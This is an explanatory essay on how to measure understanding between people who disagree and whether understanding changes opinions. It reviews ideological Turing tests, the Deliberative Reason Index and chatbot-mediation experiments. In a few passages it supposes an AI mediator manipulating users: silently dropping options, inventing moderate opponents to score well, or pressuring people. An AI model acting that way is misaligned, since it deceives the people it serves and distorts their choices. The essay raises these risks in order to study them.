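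An AI mediator could aim for this without gaining anything from moving Asha or Brian along the scale. But meta-consensus can be manufactured too. Herman and Chomsky complained that the media allowed lively debate only within limits that suited the powerful. A system that quietly dropped the free-bus option from the list would do the same on a small scale, and everyone could then sincerely agree on the choices that remained. The tests therefore have to cover the list of options as well as the final text. People also need to know enough about each other's reasons to notice when a reason is missing.

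## How can understanding be measured between people who still disagree?

Researchers can measure understanding by asking people to predict, imitate or restate what their opponents think, and then checking the answers with those opponents. People can do well without changing their own views. In the most careful test so far, people wrote reasons for views they rejected, and more than half of those reasons met a standard set by the other side's own reasons. But people may be able to pass by knowing only the other side's slogans, and it is hard to tell whether they understand a particular opponent or just that type of person.

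### Why is this harder than counting agreement?

A researcher can check Asha's guess about Brian's view only against what Brian reports. If he is guarded, or has never worked out why he opposes the charge, Asha could know him well and still score badly.

Asha's understanding of Brian's reasons is harder to measure than her understanding of his position. A position can be marked on a scale, but somebody has to judge whether her version of a reason like "it'll finish off the self-employed" is close enough to his. That could be a researcher, a panel of people on Brian's side, or Brian himself.

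People seem to be poor judges of whether they understand each other, which is a problem for the much easier approach of asking them. DeepMind did this when it asked participants in the Habermas Machine trials whether they had learned about other viewpoints. The psychologist Adam Mastroianni and two colleagues had Americans write statements as supporters of one party or the other, some sincerely and some pretending, and predict how many readers would believe them. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* reports that the predictions were right on average, but an individual writer's prediction was unrelated to how many readers believed that writer. Readers who were more confident in their guesses were not more accurate either.

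*The Ideological Turing Test* (Brand, Brady and Stafford, 2025) gives further reasons to distrust self-reports. People tend to give the answers they think researchers want, and few will describe themselves as closed-minded. Someone who can't see past their own view is also unlikely to notice that they can't. Psychologists have long used a questionnaire on "actively open-minded thinking", but a team that examined a 41-item version in 2020 found no set of items that could validly rank people.

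### Predicting the other person's answers

In the simplest test, Asha fills in a questionnaire as she thinks Brian would, and her score is her average error. Suppose the three questions are about support for the charge, trust in the council to spend the money well, and worry about tradespeople. Brian answers 2, 3 and 9. Asha guesses 3, 3 and 6, so her errors are 1, 0 and 3, and her score is about 1.3.

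That looks respectable until we ask how a stranger would have done. Say a poll shows that the average opponent of the charge answers 2, 2 and 6. Someone who had never met Brian could copy those numbers and also be off by 1.3 on average. Asha knows what opponents are like, but she has shown no knowledge of Brian in particular. A researcher can build this comparison into the score:

skill = 1 − (Asha's average error / the stranger's average error)

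Her skill here is 0. If she had put Brian's worry about tradespeople at 8, her average error would have been 0.67 and her skill 0.5.

For yes-or-no questions, Asha can give a probability. Suppose she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that Brian would accept a charge that exempts work vans. A common scoring rule penalises her by the square of her error, which is 0.09 if he would accept it and 0.49 if he wouldn't. Her expected penalty is 0.21 if she says 70 per cent and 0.30 if she says 100 per cent, so she does best by reporting the probability she believes.

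Scoring predictions requires no judges, and the score doesn't depend on whether Asha likes Brian's answers. Predictions can also cover reasons, if people divide points among a list of reasons, as Asha and Brian did earlier. But somebody has to write the list, and the choice of questions can largely determine the result.

Research on American politics mostly measures understanding between opponents by asking members of each party to guess what share of the other party holds some view, then comparing the guesses with the true share. According to Experimental History's summary of the findings, Democrats underestimate how many Republicans think that sexism exists or that immigration can be good, and Republicans overestimate how many Democrats want open borders and socialism. Each party also overestimates how much the other hates it.

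Mastroianni has two doubts about these studies. The first is that some people may use the survey to vent, so a Democrat who says most Republicans hold an outrageous view may only mean that she dislikes them. Paying people for accurate guesses should reduce this. The second, which is harder to address, is that researchers pick questions they find interesting, probably ones where they expect large errors. Someone with the opposite bias could write just as many papers about how well the parties know each other. Because nobody can draw a random sample from all possible questions, these scores can't show how well Americans understand each other in general. They can show that one group understands its opponents better than another group does on the same questions, or that people improved between two dates.

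A partial remedy is to let the people whose views are being predicted choose the questions. Brian could name the five things about the charge that matter most to him, answer a question on each, and have Asha predict his answers. The questions would at least be ones he considers important.

### Hawks, doves and libertarians

Another approach is to have people write the other side's views from scratch. In 1972, Dawes, Singer and Lemons asked students who were "hawks" or "doves" on the Vietnam War to write statements that the typical hawk and the typical dove on campus would endorse. A second group of hawks and doves then accepted or rejected the statements about their own side. In a later account quoted by the economics website Econlib (2013), the psychologist Clark McCauley reported that hawks rejected 16 of the doves' 40 statements about hawks as too extreme, while doves rejected 9 of the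 hawks' 40 statements about doves.

Hawks rejected 16 of the 40 statements that doves wrote for them, but they also rejected 11 of the 40 that fellow hawks wrote. Most of the doves' apparent 40 per cent error rate therefore reflects the difficulty of speaking for a whole group. Doves rejected 9 of the statements that hawks wrote for them and 8 of those written by their own side. McCauley calls the doves' exaggeration significant and the hawks' weak, but going by the counts alone, even the doves' difference of 5 could easily be chance.

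Dawes and his colleagues offered two explanations for the exaggeration. Moderate opinions may be harder to take in and remember, or people may exaggerate an opponent's position to make the opponent's arguments easier to dismiss. Daniel Kuehn, a commenter on the post, suggested that outsiders and insiders may also disagree about who counts as a hawk, so a dove could be accurately describing a slightly different set of people.

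The idea got its current name in 2011, after the economist Paul Krugman said in an interview that liberals could explain what conservatives think, but conservatives couldn't do the same for liberals. Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist, replied on Econlib (2011) that people could test this. He proposed an "ideological Turing test", in which a person tries to pass for a believer in the other side's views. It was named after the computer scientist Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation with a judge. Caplan would join five liberals with social science PhDs in a chat room, where liberal readers would question them for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among libertarians. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more people.

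He added that the comparison has to be between similar people, such as economists with economists, not a professor with a talk-show host. In a follow-up on Econlib, he described two ways a questioner could catch him. He doesn't follow the news, so a question about a minor scandal would expose him, and he doubted he could imitate political emotions he barely feels. Either weakness could make someone who knows the arguments perfectly well fail the test. Whether failing for the second reason is unfair depends on what we want from understanding. If Brian is angry about the charge, and Asha can recite his arguments but doesn't know he is angry, she is missing something a mediator would want her to know.

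### Six hundred people argue the other side

Brand, Brady and Stafford turned Caplan's challenge into an experiment with British participants on three topics: Brexit, Covid vaccination and veganism. They recruited 600 people to write reasons, 100 from each side of each topic. Each person imagined chatting with someone on their own side, then with someone on the other side, and wrote three reasons that each might give.

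The researchers put all the reasons into the first person and removed insults. One person had written that vaccine refusers were "idiots" who thought they would become magnetic or have trackers in them. The edited version was "I think I will become magnetic or have trackers in me." Another 1,200 people then rated how strongly they agreed with the reasons on a seven-point scale, without knowing who had written them. Each person rated 60 reasons, and ten people from each side rated each reason.

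There were two ways to pass. The absolute criterion required someone from the imitated side to choose "agree" or "strongly agree" (6 or 7 on the scale). The relative criterion required the rating to reach that side's average rating of reasons by its own members, rounded to the nearest point. The two averages and the pass rates were as follows.

| Who imitated whom | Average rating of imitated reasons | Average rating of genuine reasons | Passed, relative | Passed, absolute |
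|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans imitating non-vegans | 4.46 | 4.49 | 71% | 32% |
| Non-vegans imitating vegans | 5.81 | 6.00 | 71% | 71% |
| Vaccine supporters imitating opponents | 5.00 | 5.57 | 54% | 49% |
| Vaccine opponents imitating supporters | 5.21 | 5.96 | 54% | 54% |
| Leavers imitating Remainers | 4.88 | 5.12 | 64% | 46% |
| Remainers imitating Leavers | 4.97 | 5.23 | 66% | 44% |

Between 54 and 71 per cent of the imitations passed by the relative criterion. Brand and colleagues say this could be interpreted as either a surprising success or a surprising failure. Genuine reasons often get below-average ratings too, so 100 per cent is the wrong benchmark, and the average ratings are easier to interpret. On Brexit and veganism, the imitations were rated within about a quarter of a point of the genuine reasons. On vaccination they were rated 0.6 to 0.75 points lower, which suggests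 that people on both sides understood their opponents less accurately.

Veganism shows why the choice of criterion matters. By the absolute criterion, vegans seem much worse at understanding non-vegans (32 per cent) than non-vegans are at understanding vegans (71 per cent). But non-vegans gave lukewarm ratings to reasons on both sides, averaging 4.49 for fellow non-vegans' reasons against veganism and 4.55 for reasons in favour of it. Vegans could hardly have written something that these raters would strongly endorse as their own. The relative criterion corrects for this by lowering the threshold to 4, which means "neither agree nor disagree", but it then counts a non-vegan who neither agrees nor disagrees with a vegan's imitation as having accepted it.

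People who passed also thought somewhat better of their opponents, but the link is weak. On Brexit, 38 per cent of those who failed rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 41 per cent of those who passed. On veganism, the share who rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral was 44 per cent among those who failed and 70 per cent among those who passed under the absolute criterion, but 56 and 58 per cent under the relative one. Most of those who failed under the absolute criterion were vegans, and many vegans object to eating meat on moral grounds, which probably explains the larger difference. The vaccination study didn't include these questions.

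Neither discussing the topic often with opponents nor reading about it predicted passing, though the researchers had expected both to help. On vaccination, people who talked to opponents more often were, if anything, slightly less likely to pass. People may misremember how often they have such conversations, and some of the conversations may be arguments that teach neither side anything. Still, the result is a reason not to use the amount of contact between two sides as a measure of how well they understand each other.

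### What does a pass prove?

Raters score the test by saying how far they agree with a sentence, much as participants in the Habermas Machine trials did. Here, though, the sentence is another person's attempt to give a reason the rater might give. If Brian writes "Drivers should pay for the air they pollute" as a reason Asha might give, and she agrees with it, he has described her view correctly. He can still reject that view, and she hasn't moved towards his.

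This test only works if Brian's sentence says something particular to Asha's side. If he wrote "I want children to breathe clean air," Asha would agree, but so would nearly everyone who opposes the charge, and he would pass without knowing anything about her. Non-vegans' mild agreement with vegan arguments is a real example of this overlap. Since both sides rated every reason in this experiment, a researcher could subtract one side's rating from the other's. A reason rated 6 by supporters and 6 by opponents would score 0, while one rated 6 and 2 would score 4. Subtracting would undervalue reasons the two sides really do share, so it makes sense to report the difference alongside the pass rate.

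The test also measures knowledge of a group, not of an individual. Brand and colleagues asked what someone on the other side might say, not for the best reason or any particular person's reason. They chose this question because they see open-mindedness as awareness of the range of reasons people actually have, including bad ones. But the test favours the most common reasons. If Brian opposes the charge because his late father drove a van, Asha could pass the test on opponents in general without learning his reason.

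The economist Noah Smith raised a more basic objection on his blog Noahpinion (2014), arguing that people can pass without understanding. He said an ideology has a limited stock of questions and answers, so an impostor can memorise them. His example was Austrian economics, which starts from the axiom that humans act. Smith copied a defence of the axiom from the Mises Institute's website, said it made no sense to him, and bet that it could persuade an Austrian examiner. He compared this to the physicist Alan Sokal getting a nonsense article published in a cultural studies journal. Commenters pointed out that the journal's editors said they had wanted the article because a physicist wrote it, which makes Sokal a poor example of passing for an insider.

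Another reader replied that every exam has the problem of memorised answers, and that examiners deal with it by changing the question. The same would work here. A tester could ask what Brian would say if the council exempted work vans but doubled the price for everyone else, rather than why he opposes the charge. Asha can't answer that from a list of slogans, and Brian can say whether she got it right. Brand and colleagues accept that their test can't show what the writer believes, and say accurate mimicry is necessary for productive disagreement but may not be sufficient.

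Such a test can be run in practice, although much of Smith's complaint was that it couldn't. A commenter noted that the blogger Leah Libresco was already holding yearly contests between Catholics and atheists when Smith wrote. The commenter thought that well-informed contestants all knew the facts about the other side, but that emotion, emphasis and style gave some of them away.

### Can readers spot a pretender?

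Mastroianni, Jason Dana and Kris Nichols kept closer to Caplan's idea by asking people to detect impostors. In 2019, they had 902 Democrats and Republicans write at least 100 words beginning "I'm a REPUBLICAN because…" or "I'm a DEMOCRAT because…". The party was assigned at random, so about half of the writers were pretending, and they earned a bonus if most readers believed them. Then 746 other people each read 16 statements, guessed which were real, and could earn up to $4 for correct answers.

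Readers did no better than chance at telling real partisans from fake ones, even for their own party. Strong partisans were as good at pretending as moderates, and fake Republicans sounded as Republican as real ones. Experimental History concludes that both parties understand each other about as well as they understand themselves, and that America's divisions aren't simply a misunderstanding.

That is a lot to conclude from readers' failure to spot the fakes. They would also perform at chance if they were careless or the task gave them too little to go on. They called too many statements real. A statistical model trained on the texts got about 70 per cent right, so the fakes did differ from the genuine statements in ways that the readers missed. A reader of the post objected that anyone can write "I am a Republican", and that a paragraph isn't much harder. Unlike these readers, Turing's judge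 could ask questions. Mastroianni agrees that longer texts or live questioning might expose the pretenders, but points out that questioning might also make sincere people look suspicious.

Asking readers to spot pretenders avoids one problem with agreement ratings, since a bland statement that everyone accepts could still look fake. But style then counts as much as content, so a Republican who writes in long, formal sentences could fail while describing his own beliefs. Results also depend on the topic and the task. Mastroianni cites a study by Mike Yeomans in which people did a poor job of pretending to support or oppose Obamacare, so the good results for parties, Brexit and veganism don't mean that people will always do well.

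A post on the forum LessWrong, *On passing Complete and Honest Ideological Turing Tests (CHITTs)*, proposes a much harder version of the test. The imitator must fool observers without leaving out relevant information or making the other side look irrational. They must keep this up through very long debates with experts and be able to answer any argument they would use for their own position. The post claims that nobody can pass unless they think the other side is rational from some perspective and have no knockdown argument against it.

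The last requirement changes what the test measures. Suppose Brian opposes the charge only because he thinks plumbers will pay £15 a day, and Asha knows that the council has already exempted them. She understands his view completely, but she can't defend it against what she knows, because Brian himself would drop it if he knew about the exemption. A reply to the post makes the general objection that a person can fail because the other side is ignorant or mistaken, however well they understand it. A mediator would do better to keep the long questioning by experts and drop the demand that the imitated view survive every argument.

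### Restating a view until its owner approves

Brian is the best judge of whether Asha understands him. In the early 1950s, the American psychologist Carl Rogers suggested a rule that nobody in an argument may make their own point until they have restated the previous speaker's to that speaker's satisfaction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a more ambitious version in 2013, which Brand and colleagues quote. He said critics should re-express a position so well that its holder says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way".

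Approved restatement captures things that the other measures miss. It concerns a particular person rather than a typical opponent, and it can include the father with the van. Brian can also explain what is wrong with a restatement, which a score of 4 out of 7 wouldn't show.

Brian's approval is an imperfect measure because it depends on more than accuracy. He may be polite, or like how clever the restatement makes him sound. Dennett's standard makes this worse, because a version that Brian wishes he had thought of is not quite what he thought. A better version of his argument might also change what he believes, as the Habermas Machine's statements may have done, and his approval would then apply to his new view.

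Two additions would make the approval more informative. One is to have Brian write down his position and reasons before he sees any restatement, so that other people can compare the two texts. The other is to mix Asha's restatement of Brian with restatements of four other people who oppose the charge, and ask him to pick out his own. He would succeed by luck one time in five. If Brian and others in his position do much better than that, the restatements must contain something specific to each of them, which flattery and vagueness would not provide. Friends who know each other's phrases could cheat, but strangers talking through a mediator would find that hard.

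### The Deliberative Reason Index

Political scientists have instead measured the group as a whole. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) measures a version of meta-consensus, or agreement about the terms of a dispute, with the Deliberative Reason Index. Before and after deliberating, members of a citizens' assembly privately sort 20 to 40 statements about the issue by how much they agree with them, and rank up to about ten policy options. The index is high when any two members' policy preferences tend to be about as similar as their views on the issue.

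The calculation goes pair by pair. For each pair of people, take the correlation between their answers about the issue, c, and the correlation between their policy rankings, p. A correlation of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no relation. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, writes the index as

DRI = 1 − (2/N) × the sum of |c − p| over all N pairs

Suppose Asha, Brian and a third resident, Dev, each rank four concerns about the road charge and four options.

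- Concerns: Asha puts air first, then buses, tradespeople and privacy. Brian's order is tradespeople, privacy, air, buses. Dev's is air, tradespeople, buses, privacy.
- Options: Asha wants the full charge first, then exemptions for vans, a small flat charge and no charge. Brian wants the exact reverse. Dev puts the small charge first, then exemptions, no charge and the full charge.

Dev's concerns are close to Asha's, but his ranking of the options is closer to Brian's. The group then talks, and Dev learns that a small flat charge would barely reduce traffic. He moves exemptions to the top, followed by the full charge, the small charge and no charge. Nobody else changes anything.

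| Pair | c | p before | Gap before | p after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha and Brian | −0.6 | −1.0 | 0.4 | −1.0 | 0.4 |
| Asha and Dev | 0.8 | −0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Brian and Dev | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

The gaps add up to 2.0 before and 1.2 after, so the index rises from −0.33 to 0.20. Asha and Brian still disagree about everything they disagreed about before, but this lowers the group's score very little.

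A citizens' jury in Queensland discussed what to do about a rough track through the Daintree rainforest. Its 12 members had fairly similar concerns at the start, but their preferred policies didn't reflect this, which the researchers blame on misleading claims by both environmental groups and developers. The jury's index rose from −0.07 to 0.49. The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums that Niemeyer and colleagues studied, and most in those where members first spent time building trust and agreeing on how to talk to each other.

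Niemeyer and colleagues stress that the index doesn't measure consensus, and the example supports them. But consensus still scores perfectly. If Asha talked the other two into copying all her answers, every correlation would be 1, every gap would be 0, and the index would be 1. They reply that pressure to conform would usually change people's policy choices without changing their underlying concerns, which lowers the index. They concede that pressure on both would raise it, but as evidence against this they note that pairs who went on disagreeing about both also became more consistent. That is reassuring about these forums, but the index could still rise through conformity elsewhere.

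A more serious limitation for measuring mutual understanding is that the survey has no questions about what other people think. Asha and a stranger in another city could score a perfect 1 if their concerns differed by exactly as much as their policy preferences did. Niemeyer and colleagues treat a high score as a sign that people have come to understand how their own and others' preferences follow from their reasons. Talking may well produce both a high score and that understanding, but finding out whether Asha understands Brian requires asking her about him.

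The index is also not very informative when a group's members start with similar views. Flechtner reviewed 1,980 discussions in which five AI agents debated topics from real citizens' assemblies. The agents were as respectful as people and gave as many reasons, but they started with about a third of the diversity of views found in human assemblies, and their scores on the index rose only slightly. He recommends measuring how far apart members' views are at the start, so that nobody mistakes a discussion among like-minded members for understanding between people who disagree.

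The index also has practical problems. Flechtner gives it a range of −1 to 1, but two people with identical concerns and opposite policies would score −3 by his formula. Kreia Umbelino and Veri's *deliberr* (2026), a software package for calculating the index, offers both an original formula and an adjusted one, so scores from different studies may not be comparable. The package includes a useful check, which shuffles the links between people's concerns and their policies thousands of times to estimate how often chance alone would produce a score as high.

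The list of statements is the hardest part to get right. Researchers usually compile it from long interviews and media coverage, which takes a lot of work and follows no standard procedure, as Flechtner (2025) points out in *Automatic generation of DRI Statements*. He tried using a language model to draft the statements from news articles for a Swiss citizens' assembly on healthcare costs. This takes less work, but it can still miss a concern that newspapers seldom cover. If nobody lists the effect on tradespeople, Brian's opposition to the charge will look unconnected to anything he cares about, and that will lower the group's score on the index.

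## Does understanding an opponent change one's own opinion?

Understanding an opponent can change one's own opinion, but nobody has shown how often it does. In one experiment, students who argued against their own view moved towards the view they had argued, and much of the change lasted for weeks. In other experiments, people warmed to their opponents without changing their own opinions. The most direct test would measure both how accurately people understood their opponents and what they themselves believed afterwards, but no study covered here did this.

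Whether understanding an opponent changes someone's opinion ought to depend on the opponent's reasons, and this affects what a developer can reasonably ask of a mediator. Suppose Brian tells Asha that plumbers can't avoid the road charge because the only trade supplier is in the city centre. She didn't know that, and her support drops from 8 to 6. She now understands both Brian and the charge better. An objective that treated every change of opinion as damage would penalise the mediator for passing this on. But if Brian's main reason is that his late father drove a van, Asha can understand him completely and still have no new reason to change her mind.

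### Arguing the other side

In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) used the test as an exercise rather than a measure of understanding. They recruited 203 students at the University of Michigan who had an opinion on an issue such as abortion or affirmative action. About half, chosen at random, defended the opposite view, and the rest defended their own. Some wrote an essay, while others spent 25 minutes preparing and 25 minutes debating another student in an anonymous text chat. Fellow students judged who had the better argument and who was pretending, and participants won the main bonus only if they did well on both.

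The researchers recorded opinions and feelings beforehand, immediately afterwards and two to six weeks later. The table shows the average change, measured in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean movement towards the other side, or warmer feelings. An asterisk marks changes that are statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Task | People | Opinion, straight after | Opinion, weeks later | Warmth, straight after | Warmth, weeks later |
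|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote for the opposite side | 25 | 0.91* | 0.73* | 0.45* | −0.15 |
| Debated for the opposite side | 75 | 0.61* | 0.50* | 0.26* | 0.37* |
| Wrote for their own side | 27 | 0.13 | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Debated for their own side | 76 | 0.19* | 0.29* | 0.16 | 0.15 |

The paper's abstract gives 0.51 for the immediate change among people who debated for the opposite side, but its results section and tables give 0.61.

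Some movement towards the other side would appear even if the task did nothing. The researchers left out people with neutral opinions, and someone who already "strongly agrees" can only stay put or move towards the other side, so careless answers would look like open-mindedness. But the students who wrote for their own side answered on the same scale and barely moved, so most of the 0.91 shift is probably real.

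The debate results are harder to interpret because students who defended their own view also changed their opinions. Weeks later, the gap between the two debating groups was 0.22, and its uncertainty range included zero. The researchers paired students who held the same view and had one pretend to disagree, so any new arguments came from someone who didn't believe them.

Overall, 58 per cent of participants answered the follow-up survey. The writing groups were small, and only 13 members of one and 14 of the other responded. The debates took place in 2023 and the essays were written in 2024, so participants were not randomly assigned to write or debate. This makes the comparison between writing and debating weaker than the comparison between sides. The participants were mostly liberal students who had said they were willing to discuss the issue.

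The bonus is a bigger problem, because to win it students had to make the best argument as well as seem authentic. This gave them a reason to look for strong arguments and leave out the weak ones that an accurate description of their opponents would include. Students could search the web and use language models to prepare, so they may have found arguments that few real opponents use. Their opinions may therefore have changed because they built a good case rather than because they understood the people on the other side.

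If understanding caused the change in opinion, the best imitators might be expected to change their opinions most. Gamba and colleagues found no sign of this. Participants whom the judges thought authentic changed their opinions no more than the others, and immediately afterwards, those who won on both counts had changed theirs slightly less. This is weak evidence, since half the participants were defending their own view and had nothing to imitate. The researchers also didn't check whether participants' ideas of the other side matched what its members believed.

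### Learning from a stand-in

Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, did check accuracy. They asked 500 American Democrats and Republicans six questions about green consumption, such as whether they would put up with inconvenience to help the environment, and had them guess how a typical member of the other party would answer. Participants then each spent ten minutes talking to a chatbot that spoke as a member of the other party, and were told to find out how that party thinks about environmental policy.

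On a five-point scale, the average error fell from 1.19 to 0.80. Warmth towards the other party rose from 29.3 to 33.7 out of 100. Democrats' initial estimates were further off than Republicans'. They had put Republicans at 2.16 on average, while Republicans put themselves at 3.73, so Democrats had mistaken mild supporters of green consumption for opponents.

When the researchers put the same six questions to the chatbots, the Republican bot scored 3.08 and the Democratic bot 4.58, both more extreme than the real partisans. The Republican bot was still much closer to the truth than most Democrats' guesses. The Democratic bot was further from real Democrats' score (4.15) than the average Republican guess was (3.96), yet Republicans also became more accurate. This was possible because individual Republicans' guesses were scattered, with an average error of about 0.7. If every Republican had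 copied the bot's answers, their average error would have fallen to about 0.4, though they would all have slightly exaggerated Democrats' views.

The accuracy measurement also had no control group, so some of the gain could come from answering the same questions twice. The evidence on warmth is better. In a separate experiment, Democrats who talked to a Republican bot afterwards rated their warmth toward Republicans at 29 out of 100, compared with 17 among those who argued with a bot about cats and dogs or played Space Invaders. In another experiment, the bot raised warmth by nearly 10 points at first, but a week later the gain was only about 1 point.

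The study didn't measure whether participants' own opinions changed. Participants answered the six questions for themselves only so that the researchers could check the guesses against true answers, and they didn't answer them again after the chat. Policy views weren't an outcome in any of the five experiments. A Democrat who discovered that Republicans care about waste may have kept exactly the same views on environmental regulation or softened them. The study therefore can't show that people can learn about opponents without being persuaded.

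### Warmer feelings, same opinions

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, measured people's opinions before and after a short conversation with a chatbot. Before the conversation, 1,983 American adults each chose an issue that mattered to them and wrote down their position. The chatbot presented itself as a member of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them.

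The largest effects came from a bot that belonged to the other party but agreed with the participant. Compared with an agreeing bot from the participant's own party, it narrowed the gap between participants' warmth towards the two parties by 5.3 points, from a starting average of 47.5. It also reduced how far apart they thought the parties were on the issue by 9.6 points out of 100. Participants' own positions didn't detectably shift.

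That last result is unsurprising where the bot agreed with people, since it gave them no reason to change their minds. More informatively, Kim and colleagues also found no effect on opinions when the bot disagreed. By contrast, models did change opinions when Hackenburg and colleagues told them to persuade. A polite objection to a view someone cares about therefore seems much less persuasive than a deliberate attempt to change it.

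People can come to see the parties as closer together without judging the gap between them more accurately. The agreeable bot agreed with whatever the participant had written, so two Democrats who disagreed about tariffs would each meet a Republican who shared their view. This would push their estimates of Republican opinion in opposite directions, even though actual Republican opinion was the same. A system rewarded for making opponents seem closer could therefore do well by inventing moderate opponents.

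The effects on warmth and on the perceived gap between the parties had disappeared by a follow-up at least four weeks later. Participants also enjoyed these conversations less than talking to a bot from their own party that agreed with them. A mediator trained on user satisfaction would therefore learn to hold the kind of conversation that did least to reduce hostility.

An earlier experiment found that AI could improve a political conversation without causing any additional change of opinion. In October 2022, Argyle, Bail and colleagues paired 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun laws (*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, 2023). In some pairs, one person received suggestions from the language model GPT-3 for rewording their messages. The suggestions restated the partner's point, acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, or made the message more polite.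 People accepted about two-thirds of them.

The partners of people who received suggestions rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher on questions such as whether they felt heard and understood. These partners also became more willing to respect opponents in general, by 2.5 points on average and about 6 in conversations that ran to full length. Opinions on gun laws moved slightly in all the conversations, but no more with the assistant than without it. Argyle and colleagues found no lasting effects nearly three months later.

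These ratings show only that people felt understood. If Brian sends Asha a good restatement of her view, written by GPT-3, she may conclude that he understands her, though he may have clicked on it because it sounded polite. People who received the suggestions did become more respectful of opponents, but nobody tested whether they knew their partner's position any better.

### When the AI argues back

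*Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating hearing the other side's arguments from making them. In the study, 527 Americans argued for or against their own view on an issue such as postal voting. Most argued with a chatbot that took whichever side they were not defending, and 58 wrote an essay alone. In the chatbot conversations, people who defended their own view heard the opposing case from the AI, while those who argued against their own view had to make that case themselves and heard the AI defend what they believed.

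People who defended their own view against the AI moved 0.20 standard deviations further towards the other side than people who argued against their own view. The researchers had expected the reverse. Those who defended their view against the AI also moved 0.43 standard deviations further than people who defended their own view in an essay, although this figure is imprecise because so few people wrote essays.

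This seems to contradict the Michigan results, where students who debated for the opposite side moved more than those who debated for their own. One likely explanation is that people moved towards whichever side had the better advocate. The Michigan students had 25 minutes to prepare and debated another student, while Zhu and colleagues' participants debated GPT-5.1, usually for about 15 minutes. If Asha struggles to argue against the charge while GPT-5.1 argues fluently for her original view, she has little reason to reconsider. The two studies also differed in how hard people tried. About 17 per cent of the online participants assigned to argue against their own view didn't do so.

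People's ratings of how well they had taken the other side's perspective followed the same pattern. Those who argued against their own view scored lower with the AI than in an essay, while those who defended their own view scored higher with the AI than alone. This suggests that an AI partner can make it easier or harder to imagine the other side, depending on which side the AI takes, though the scores are self-reported.

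Arguing the other side may have a delayed benefit. People who had argued against their own view described themselves as slightly better at seeing other perspectives in a second session two weeks later than they had in the first. Zhu and colleagues suggest a "sleeper effect", in which people forget why they dismissed an argument sooner than they forget the argument itself. They treat this as a hypothesis because they hadn't planned the analysis and a third of participants didn't return for the second session.

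### Three reasons a view might move

A shift towards the other side can have at least three causes, and they don't all deserve the same response.

The first is new reasons. Asha learns about the trade supplier and gives that information the weight it deserves. This is ordinary learning, and a mediator should not prevent it.

The second is self-persuasion, in which people come to believe a case because they have made it. Gamba and colleagues connect their results with earlier research on self-persuasion at international debating competitions. Psychologists have often found that people are persuaded more, and for longer, by arguments they produce themselves than by arguments they receive, though the difference shrinks when the arguments are hard to produce. Self-persuasion is a doubtful guide to the truth because it can favour whichever side a person was given. If an exercise had Asha write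 Brian's case but never had Brian write hers, it would push the pair towards his view, even if it was only meant to help her understand him.

The third is pressure from the system. It might press a point repeatedly, present one side's arguments more attractively, or make it awkward to keep disagreeing. Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Zhu and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing their study as data collection for training AI.

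Existing experiments don't separate these causes. The Michigan essay writers may have been persuaded by making a case themselves or by new arguments they found while preparing it. People who defended their own view against GPT-5.1 never argued for the other side, so their extra movement must have come from new reasons or pressure. The AI tried to win in half of these conversations and looked for common ground in the other half, with no clear difference in how much people's feelings about the other side improved. This is slight evidence against pressure, but it concerns people's feelings about the other side rather than their opinions.

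A better experiment would first show people a list of arguments for the other side and ask which ones they already knew. It would then randomly assign them to sessions that differ in one respect at a time. The numbers below are invented, and show how far people's opinions move towards the other side on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Session | Average movement |
|---|---|
| Does an unrelated task | 1 |
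| Reads familiar arguments, which the system explains neutrally | 2 |
| Reads unfamiliar arguments, which the system explains neutrally | 7 |
| Writes a case from familiar arguments, which the system explains neutrally | 5 |
| Reads familiar arguments, which the system uses to persuade | 4 |

Compared with the baseline in the second row, unfamiliar arguments add 5 points, writing the case adds 3, and a system trying to persuade adds 2. The unrelated task measures how much opinions drift on their own. The unfamiliar arguments would have to be about as strong as the familiar ones, or the 5-point difference would partly reflect their quality. A follow-up a month later would show which effects last.

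None of this yet tests whether understanding a person, as opposed to hearing arguments, changes one's opinion. To test this, the researchers could vary what people learn about a real opponent. Some would learn a reason that bears on the policy, like the trade supplier, and others would learn one that explains the opponent without bearing on the policy, like the father's van. Both groups should get better at predicting what the opponent thinks. If only the first group changes its mind, the information about the policy caused the change. If the second group does too, Hannon was right to suspect that it is hard to see a view from the inside without finding it somewhat appropriate.

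### Do accuracy, warmth and opinion move together?

The studies each measured some of the three outcomes.

| Study | Accuracy about opponents | Feelings towards opponents | Own opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamba and colleagues, opposite side | Not measured | Warmer, but only debaters stayed warmer | Moved, and stayed moved |
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Improved | Warmer, mostly gone after a week | Not measured after the chat |
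| Kim and colleagues, agreeable opponent | Not measured | Warmer, gone after a month | No detectable effect |
| Zhu and colleagues, own side against AI | Not measured | More favourable, but not lasting | Moved more than after an essay |
| Argyle and colleagues | Not measured | More respectful, gone after three months | No extra movement |

Warmth toward opponents and opinions on an issue can change independently. After talking to an agreeable opponent, people felt warmer toward the other party but did not change their position on the issue. The Michigan essay writers kept most of their change of opinion after the warmth had gone. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, both feelings and opinions changed, but changed opinions could account for only about 15 per cent of the own-side group's advantage in feelings.

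Lira Luttges and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans both became more accurate and warmer on average, but individual gains in accuracy and warmth were only loosely connected. The correlation between them was modest among Democrats (0.22) and close to zero among Republicans (−0.01). A mediator's effect on people's feelings is therefore a poor measure of what they have learned.

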